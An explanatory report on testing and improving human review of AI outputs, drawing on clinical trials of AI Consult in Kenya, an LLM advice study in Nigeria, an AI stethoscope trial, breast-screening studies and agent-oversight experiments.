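A simulated test can show that people with 26 seconds per case correct more errors than they introduce, but they may check differently once the patients are real. To confirm the result, an organisation can first run the AI without showing anyone its output, then let a few people use it under supervision, and finally compare people with and without it in a randomised trial. Each step exposes more patients to any fault in the system, so the organisation should fix the faults it finds before starting the next one.

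### Silent running

During silent running, the AI processes live cases and stores its output while staff work as before. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. AI Consult reads the medical record as a clinician fills it in and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shadow mode" that logged these signals without showing them to the clinician.

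Silent running gives the AI's error rate on the service's own cases if experts judge a random sample of the outputs. It also shows how many alerts people would get, and when. Among Penda's clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, 45 to 50% of visits started with at least one red alert. If each takes 30 seconds to read and resolve, a clinician who sees 40 patients a day would spend about ten minutes a day on red alerts, counting only the first in each visit. Evaluators can also compare the stored outputs with what staff decided without them, which gives a baseline for unaided decisions at the real pace of work, including busy hours.

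The catch rate and the false override rate can't be measured when nobody sees an output to accept or reject. Microsoft's planned study of MAI-DxO in Boston has the same limit. The number of alerts can also change once people see them. Among clinicians who could see AI Consult's signals, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% as the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes.

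Patients can be harmed when a tool logs alerts without showing them to clinicians. During Penda's rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit to a clinician without access to the tool. AI Consult had logged several red alerts about the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and Korom and colleagues judge that these might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. Before running a tool silently, an organisation should decide whether someone will review the most serious alerts in time to act. The evaluator can then analyse those cases separately.

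### Small supervised use

Next, a few people use the AI on real cases while experienced colleagues review their decisions and observers watch them work. This is the first chance to see how long people take to check the AI's output in practice, and it often reveals problems that slow them down.

Penda's staff followed clinicians at every clinic during the first month and found that AI Consult's answers were arriving late. Response time had risen sharply because many clinicians were using the tool at once, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed. Engineers brought the average below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so an alert about a medicine could arrive after the patient had received it. Penda had to coach them to type their notes during the visit.

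Early software faults can endanger patients. In this first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

A small group can't provide a precise catch rate. Suppose five clinicians handle 100 cases each and the AI is wrong in 5% of them. If they catch 15 of the 25 errors, the true catch rate could be from about 41% to 77%, even before allowing for differences between the clinicians. If no patient comes to serious harm in the 500 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 170. Pilot conditions also tend to be easier than normal use, so a good result at this stage is weak evidence of how well clinicians will catch errors on a busy evening six months later.

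### A randomised trial

A randomised trial measures how the AI affects patients. Randomising each patient to care with or without the AI is simplest, but a clinician who has read the AI's advice on one patient will remember it when treating the next patient without the AI. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician or practice.

A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs more patients, because those who share a clinician tend to have similar results. The sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, the same factor as for several decisions by one reviewer, where m is now the number of patients per clinician and r is the correlation between their results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the 2026 trial of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial planned for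 about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5. That factor implies a correlation of less than 0.01, but it still meant the trial needed 50% more patients than if they had been randomised individually.

The choice of cluster also affects the workload. If clinicians in one clinic share a waiting room and those with the AI take longer, their colleagues without it have to see more patients. In the 2025 study, the median clinician contributed 395 visits with AI Consult and 428 without, which hints at this effect but could be chance. If the comparison group had to hurry because of the AI, the AI will look better than it is. Assigning whole clinics avoids the problem but leaves fewer, larger clusters.

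Two reporting guidelines cover how people used the AI. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for early, small-scale clinical studies. Researchers following it should describe the users and their training, when in the workflow users saw the output, and who made the final decision. They should also report how often people used the system as intended, how often they agreed with it, why they departed from its advice, and how usable it was. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard guideline for randomised trials, covers what expertise users needed, how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and the results of any error analysis. Neither has a separate item for the time people spent on each decision or the number of cases waiting. A trial can follow both without showing how hurried users were, so the evaluator should add these figures.

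### AI Consult in Kenya

In most of the experiments described so far, a person checked an AI's answer. With AI Consult, the clinician writes down her own decision first and the software comments on it. She then has to judge the comment, often with the patient in front of her. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training instead of a doctor's degree.

In the 2025 study, Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, giving AI Consult to 57 and leaving 49 without it. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer history-taking errors, 10% fewer errors in ordering tests, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer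 treatment errors than those without it.

Errors were still very common. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only "fair" on the usual statistical scale.

The AI seems to have done little until managers got people to respond to it. In the first month, about 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the share was almost as high among clinicians who could see the alerts as among those who couldn't. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Managers then coached the clinicians who saw the alerts and told each one how she ranked among her colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison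 group, where nobody saw the alerts. Engineers had also improved the software in the meantime, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. The comparison group got no coaching, so part of the benefit may come from the extra attention rather than the AI.

Clinicians with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes per patient compared with 13.0 without the tool. If the average visit grew by as much, Penda's 1,000 or so daily visits would need about 57 more hours of clinicians' time each day. The extra time may itself have prevented errors. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with the AI even among visits of equal length, but visit length was not randomized, and a 15-minute visit may mean a harder case in one group than in the other. A third group with three more minutes per patient and no AI would have helped to separate the effect of the tool from that of the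 extra time.

Patients' reports did not differ clearly between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for an independent trial.

In the trial, which followed almost immediately, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

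After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of treatment failure were 23% *lower* with the AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the effect probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, so if its patients tend to do worse, they would raise the AI group's unadjusted failure rate more. The adjusted result is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

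The records did improve. Expert reviewers rated 2,000 visits without knowing which had involved the AI, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the notes or the treatment plan were about 70% greater with AI Consult. AI Consult did not change how often officers used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

### Why better records did not lead to healthier patients

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from an advisory tool. If the true fall was from 2% to 1.5%, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 36,000 patients, using the formula given earlier and the trial's allowances for clustering and dropout.

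The outcome a trial measures may also be too far removed from the errors to show the benefit of preventing them. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure. Preventing errors in 7% of visits, as the 2025 study suggests AI Consult did, would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need some 300,000 patients to detect that, even without allowing for clustering. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer than treatment failures.

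Another explanation is that officers did not act on the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. These figures imply that in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, an officer did not fully follow mostly or entirely sound advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but that would help little if officers kept responding this way.

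Time may be part of the reason. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and nobody offered the officers incentives to use the tool. The earlier study that year included coaching, and its visits were longer and more alerts were resolved. This pattern fits the experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people with little time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. But the two studies differed in other ways and may have measured time differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Officers may also have found some advice impractical, or been reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

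The two groups may also have differed less than they appeared to, which would make any benefit look smaller than it was. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before and may have remembered what they learned from it. Officers in the same clinic could also exchange advice.

Finally, the records may have improved more than the care, so someone has to examine patients to find out whether care improved. AI Consult bases its alerts on the record, and a clinician can sometimes turn a red alert green by writing more. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Treatment errors fell by 13% when physicians rated the records and by 19 to 22% when language models did. Language models may favor the kind of record that another model's alerts encourage.

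### Checking the plans against the patient in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which came first. (A software error spoiled this blinding in the first weeks, so the ratings cover only the last 491 patients.)

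In response to the advice, the workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of cases, they said the AI had helped them give better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The rate of missing medicines fell slightly, by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

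The results for laboratory tests were similar. After receiving the AI's advice, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

University physicians who saw only the written records were much more impressed. For 59 patients chosen because the ratings suggested serious errors or large changes, they found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients saw no clear improvement. This supports the suspicion that reviewers of records reward better writing, since they can't notice a symptom that the worker never asked about. But the university physicians also had more training, and they may have been right to value the AI's advice more highly for patients with uncontrolled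 high blood pressure, who accounted for much of the disagreement.

The Kano result is a reason for caution about treating the Kenyan findings as proof of better care, because those findings also rest on written records. It doesn't refute them, since the workers in Kano had different training, used a different tool and did not treat the patients themselves.

The study also measured how well workers filtered the model's advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, with a signal detection sensitivity close to zero. They reported an AI error in 0.5% of cases, although over half agreed in a final survey that the advice had contained errors.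 They had to fill in an explanation to report an error, which may have put them off.

Haste is not an obvious cause here, since research staff accompanied each patient through the study and the workers had no treatment to give. Nearly 90% of the workers thought the feedback was worth the additional time. They may have lacked the knowledge to judge the advice, and a few more minutes would not have given them that knowledge. This remains a guess without a comparison of different time limits.

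### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

People can also save time by not using the AI at all. TRICORDER, a trial in British general practice, tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical signals and checks them for heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 practices received the device and training and 109 carried on as usual. Together, the practices had over 1.5 million registered patients.

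The randomised comparison was an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every practice in its assigned group, whether or not its doctors used the device. After a year, practices assigned the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02. According to Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the stethoscope group did not find significantly more atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

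A per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who received the intervention as planned, compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the other practices. Doctors diagnosed heart failure 2.3 times as often in the examined patients, atrial fibrillation 3.5 times as often and valve disease 1.9 times as often.

The second comparison is no longer randomised, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). A doctor is more likely to use the device when she already suspects a heart problem, and statistical matching can't remove all of the resulting difference between the groups. The comparison also covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link the records of the rest. News reports in 2025 had presented only the per-protocol result, which made the trial sound like a success.

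The device may help the patients it is used on, but probably by less than the per-protocol figures suggest. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations, enough to cover at most 1.8% of their patients. As a rough calculation, if those patients would have accounted for 2% of heart failure diagnoses without the device, doubling the diagnoses among them would raise the practices' total by only 2%. An increase of that size is barely compatible with the randomised result. But doctors probably examined people at higher risk, who would account for a larger share of diagnoses, so a true doubling should have shown up in the total.

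Doctors used the AI stethoscope very little, with 972 users averaging about 13 examinations each. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Kelshiker, quoted by Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, blames extra steps in routine care and poor links to the record system. Besides making the 15-second recording, a doctor has to fetch the device and deal with the result. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors, since two thirds of the people flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

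The randomised result is the one that matters to a buyer, because it includes doctors who have the device but don't use it. AI Consult avoided the problem of non-use by running automatically. Penda's first version required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

In breast screening, AI has reduced radiologists' work without harming accuracy. The final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, appeared in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. About 90% of the images went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists made about 1.2 readings per woman with AI, compared with 2.1 without it.

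The new results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round. These cancers reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time and that most services never get to count. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

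Radiologists with AI detected about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. The evidence that reducing radiologists' reading workload did no harm is stronger than the evidence that AI improved women's health.

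If the AI removed only the quick readings, the percentage of time saved would be lower than the percentage of readings removed, but German data suggest that the difference is small. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using an AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on images that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, sending 90% of images to one reader instead of two would cut readings by 45% and reading time by 42%.

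PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, is one of the few studies in live service to record both reading time per case and how radiologists responded to alerts. The median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 seconds for images without a tag and 99 seconds when the AI raised an alert. Alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged an image unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study can't yet show how many of the rejected alerts were also right.

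Overall, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and slightly fewer women in the AI group were called back. But radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. They had no reading times without AI, so the study can't show that the AI made reading faster. Radiologists may read an image tagged normal quickly because they trust the tag or because the image is easy.

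AI may save radiologists less time than the reduction in readings suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that the median reading in Norway's screening programme took 25 seconds without AI, and estimates that all screen reading takes up 9% of breast radiologists' work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that. If the AI also raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would take more time than the AI had saved.

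### No trial has randomised the workload

None of these studies assigned some people a heavy workload and others a light one, so they show how the AI performed at whatever pace people happened to be working. The studies vary widely in what they recorded about that pace.

| Study | Assigned at random | Time per case | Response to the AI | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | Median 16.4 min with AI, 13.0 without | Red alert unresolved in 20% of visits, 40% when hidden | Median 395 visits per clinician with AI, 428 without |
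| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians | Median 11 min in both groups | 20% of red alerts followed fully, 57% partly | About 90 study patients per clinician |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Order in which physicians rated the plans | Most workers thought the extra time worthwhile | A third of recommendations followed | 25 to 40 study patients per worker |
| Kelshiker and colleagues | Practices | 15-second recording | Most practices stopped or rarely used it | About 13 examinations per user |
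| Gommers and colleagues | Women | 1.2 readings per woman, 2.1 without AI | About 90% of images read once | 44% fewer readings |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Nothing | Median 16 s if tagged normal, 30 s if untagged, 99 s with an alert | 48% of alerts accepted | 57% of images tagged normal |

The Kenyan trial came closest to testing the effect of workload, by comparing the AI's effect at different times of the day and week. It found no evidence of a difference, but with about 200 treatment failures in all, it could have detected only a very large one. A night shift also isn't necessarily busier than a day shift, so these comparisons may not reflect workload.

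An organisation can test whether the AI's effect depends on workload by randomly assigning extra staff, which avoids the danger to patients of overloading clinicians on purpose. Suppose it has one spare clinician and ten clinics that could use her, half of which have the AI. It can draw lots each day to decide which clinic gets her, then compare the AI's effect on days with and without the extra help. It should also check the logs to confirm that the help gave people more time per case, since a clinic might use it to accept more patients.

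Such a trial has to be large, because detecting a difference between the AI's effects on busy and quiet days takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The Kenyan trial was too small for its main outcome, treatment failure, so a workload trial should use a more frequent outcome, such as the share of justified alerts that people act on. In Kenya, experts could judge 1,000 alerts from a trial that produced only 196 treatment failures.

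## What to change when the joint error rate is too high

The remedy depends on which test result was bad. If reviewers miss many errors even with ample time, they need a better way to check. If they overturn too many correct outputs, telling them to be more critical could make things worse. If they catch most errors with ample time but few at working speed, the service has to find more time for the checks that matter. These problems can occur together. In the sample results table, most of the errors missed at 14 seconds were due to haste, but at 26 seconds false overrides made up 2.1 of the 3.5 percentage points of error.

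After any change, the evaluator has to repeat the test at working speed, with new planted errors in case reviewers recognise the old ones. The retest should measure both the catch rate and the false override rate, because a change that improves one often worsens the other.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers miss errors because they start from the AI's answer, the software can hide that answer until they have recorded their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think through a case before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea from medical decision-making to AI advice. In its experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

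Judging first also worked well in an experiment with trainee teachers in China, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who judged first got 53.5% right, and trainees who saw the AI's advice first got 37.3%. Those who judged first also copied the misleading advice less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the advice was good, the two groups got 65.2% and 66.2% right, a difference that chance could explain. But if that one-point loss is real, judging first would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong in fewer than about 6% of cases, because the loss would apply to nearly every case.

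The benefit of having people judge before they see the AI's answer can disappear once they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated how likely a defendant was to be guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgment. After that step, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

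*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an AI that was breaking down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording, while the other half answered first and could then change their answer. For the last ten cases, the researchers also showed the picture of a different recording with each sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

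Accuracy with the AI fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. These figures are also catch rates, because the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so the mismatched pictures probably explain little of the decline; people gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked.

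The experiment doesn't establish that judging first does harm. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Everyone also did the blocks in the same order, and a real AI seldom drops to 0%. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so it is unclear how they would have done in a hurry.

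Judging first can protect a correct answer only if the person keeps it. Yan's trainees could check the advice against a written scenario, while the physicians had to trust their own hearing over an AI with an impressive reputation. That may explain why the method helped the trainees but not the physicians. The method has also failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which none of three forcing methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

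Having people judge a case before they see the AI's opinion also takes time. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs. Physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI's opinion first took 631. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, judging first took 723 seconds, 15% longer than seeing the AI's opinion first. The physicians scored 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI went first, again a difference that could be chance. Many people also dislike the method. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

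A retest of this method should record each reviewer's first and final answers, to show how many correct answers people abandon. The first answer has to fit within the same 26 seconds, as it would in actual use. A doctor reviewing draft replies can't write her own reply in that time, but she could record whether the message is urgent before the draft appears. That would take a few seconds and target the most dangerous errors.

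### Making errors quicker to find

Reviewers who run out of time may only need easier access to the evidence. If the software shows the relevant passage of the record beside the AI's output, a check that used to take a minute may take ten seconds. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. The tool for default judgments probably met that condition because it quoted passages from the case file.

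In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in which they tried to make an AI agent's errors easier to find. The agent carries out tasks in a web browser, such as working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Its interface lists every step it has taken, with screenshots. In the first study, 12 people ran tasks with the agent, and ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. Most commonly, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

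The second study compared three types of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The list took longest to use, at about 525 seconds per task against 390 for the other two.

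For the final study, the researchers built the list into the full record of steps and linked each item to the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per result | 233 s | 221 s |
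| Average time when the person recognised an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they recognised no more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped rejecting correct results. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was right. The green ticks may have contributed, since the display showed one beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent was mistaken.

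With only 12 participants, chance could explain the time saved. The researchers also prepared the highlights and lists by hand, which a working product would have to do automatically. They set a soft limit of five minutes and let people redo the task in a browser, so people may have missed the other 11 errors for reasons other than a lack of time. Where reviewers have 26 seconds, a display that saves time could raise the catch rate, as long as managers don't respond by giving them more cases.

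An organisation should start with the errors that reviewers missed in its own test. If reviewers missed most of these errors without opening the record, as in the sample results, the software should show the relevant part of the record next to the output, along with what the AI assumed or couldn't find. When the organisation retests, it has to count the errors reviewers catch at a fixed speed and ask them how confident they are, because time saved and user satisfaction can both improve while the catch rate stays the same.

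### Reducing false overrides

Reviewers who overturn many correct outputs are giving the AI too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. In a simulation, giving the model the right amount of trust recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy, but doing the same with a much weaker model recovered almost nothing.

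*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and less because they distrusted the AI. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may therefore help less than showing them how often their own overrides were wrong. This feedback takes little of their time, but someone has to establish the right answers. It could also make reviewers trust the AI too much, so the retest has to confirm that they still catch its errors.

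A second opinion on every override would add little time, but it could raise the joint error rate because a second reviewer also undoes good corrections. At 26 seconds in the sample results, reviewers changed about 5.7% of outputs, so spending another minute on each of those would add an average of 3.4 seconds per case. At the rates in Berger and colleagues' simulation of second opinions, the joint error rate would rise from 3.5% to about 3.9%. To lower the error rate, the second reviewer has to know more than the first or have information that the first did not look at.

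### Checking fewer cases for longer

When time is short, a service can check some cases properly and let the AI's output stand in the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the November 2026 simulation of US food assistance, compares ways of choosing which cases to check. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate, measured in dollars, reaches 6%. Experienced staff can check cases before payment, but states don't have enough staff to check them all.

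*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses real errors from audits of 2024 payments to simulate three methods of finding them. In the first, a statistical risk score selects the cases, and reviewers search chosen parts of each, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines the two: reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

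Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above the threshold, the combined method brings 26 below it, risk scores alone bring 25 and flags alone bring 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores succeed, risk scores typically take about seven times as much of reviewers' time. Flags alone don't bring the rate below the threshold in places such as Massachusetts, because a model that reads the file can't detect income that the applicant never reported.

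The simulation assumes that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. It also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are real. Nobody has measured these rates for such a tool, and they account for much of the combined method's advantage over risk scores. If ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, risk scores cost only 2.8 times as much as the combined method. If those searches take five minutes instead of ten, the ratio is 3.5. Ten minutes may well be too long, since experienced caseworkers in one state needed less than five to check both earned and unearned income.

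Under these assumptions, showing reviewers where to look in a case saves more time than choosing the right cases. Even if the risk score identified exactly which cases contained an error, searching them without flags would still take three times as long as the combined method.

The cases most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth checking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm the error would cause and how long the check would take. A service can also select parts of a case for review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies this in scientific peer review, where an AI rates every aspect of a paper and a person re-examines only a few. The Swedish MASAI trial selected cases by risk on a large scale. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*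 explains that only images with a high risk score went to two radiologists.

The invented Models A and B illustrate when it helps to review only the riskiest cases. The service has 6,480 cases a day and 18 hours of reviewing time, enough for ten seconds on every case or 60 seconds on a sixth of them. A risk score ranks the outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, and reviewers check the top sixth. Running the score on stored cases with known answers shows what share of the AI's errors falls in that sixth. The table gives the number of wrong decisions per day, using the same catch rates and 1% false override rate as before.

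| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 518 | 324 |
| 10 s on every case | 267 | 353 |
| 60 s on a random sixth | 451 | 286 |
| 60 s on the riskiest sixth, containing half of the errors | 293 | 187 |
| 60 s on the riskiest sixth, containing three quarters of the errors | 175 | 114 |

With Model B, whose errors are hard to spot, longer checks on even a random sixth of cases are better than a glance at every case. With Model A, a glance catches most errors, so longer checks on the riskiest sixth are better only if that sixth contains more than about 56% of the errors. An organisation therefore needs to know how its reviewers' catch rate changes with the time spent on each case and how well its risk score predicts errors.

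The example assumes that reviewers treat selected cases like any others. Reviewers who know that a case was selected because the AI may be wrong might overturn more correct outputs. A false override rate of 5% in the selected sixth would raise Model B's 187 errors to about 224. A retest should therefore use the selected cases, with the label reviewers will see. It should also include a random sample of the cases not selected by the score, checked with ample time, because no reviewer would otherwise find the errors in them.

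### Adding staff or capping the volume

Adding reviewers gives each case more time without leaving any case unchecked. The sample results allow a rough estimate of the extra hours needed and the errors prevented. On an ordinary day with 1,800 cases, going from 26 seconds per case to ample time would take about 16 more hours of reviewing and prevent about 16 errors, or one per hour. On the busiest days, with 2,700 cases, going from 14 to 26 seconds per case would take nine more hours and prevent about 51 errors, or about one every 11 minutes. Temporary help at peak times would therefore prevent far more errors per hour than a permanently larger team, if the service can find people who know the work.

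The test has already measured the error rate at the slower speed, so a full retest may be unnecessary. The organisation still has to test the new reviewers, who may catch fewer errors than their experienced colleagues, and check the logs to confirm that the time per case rises.

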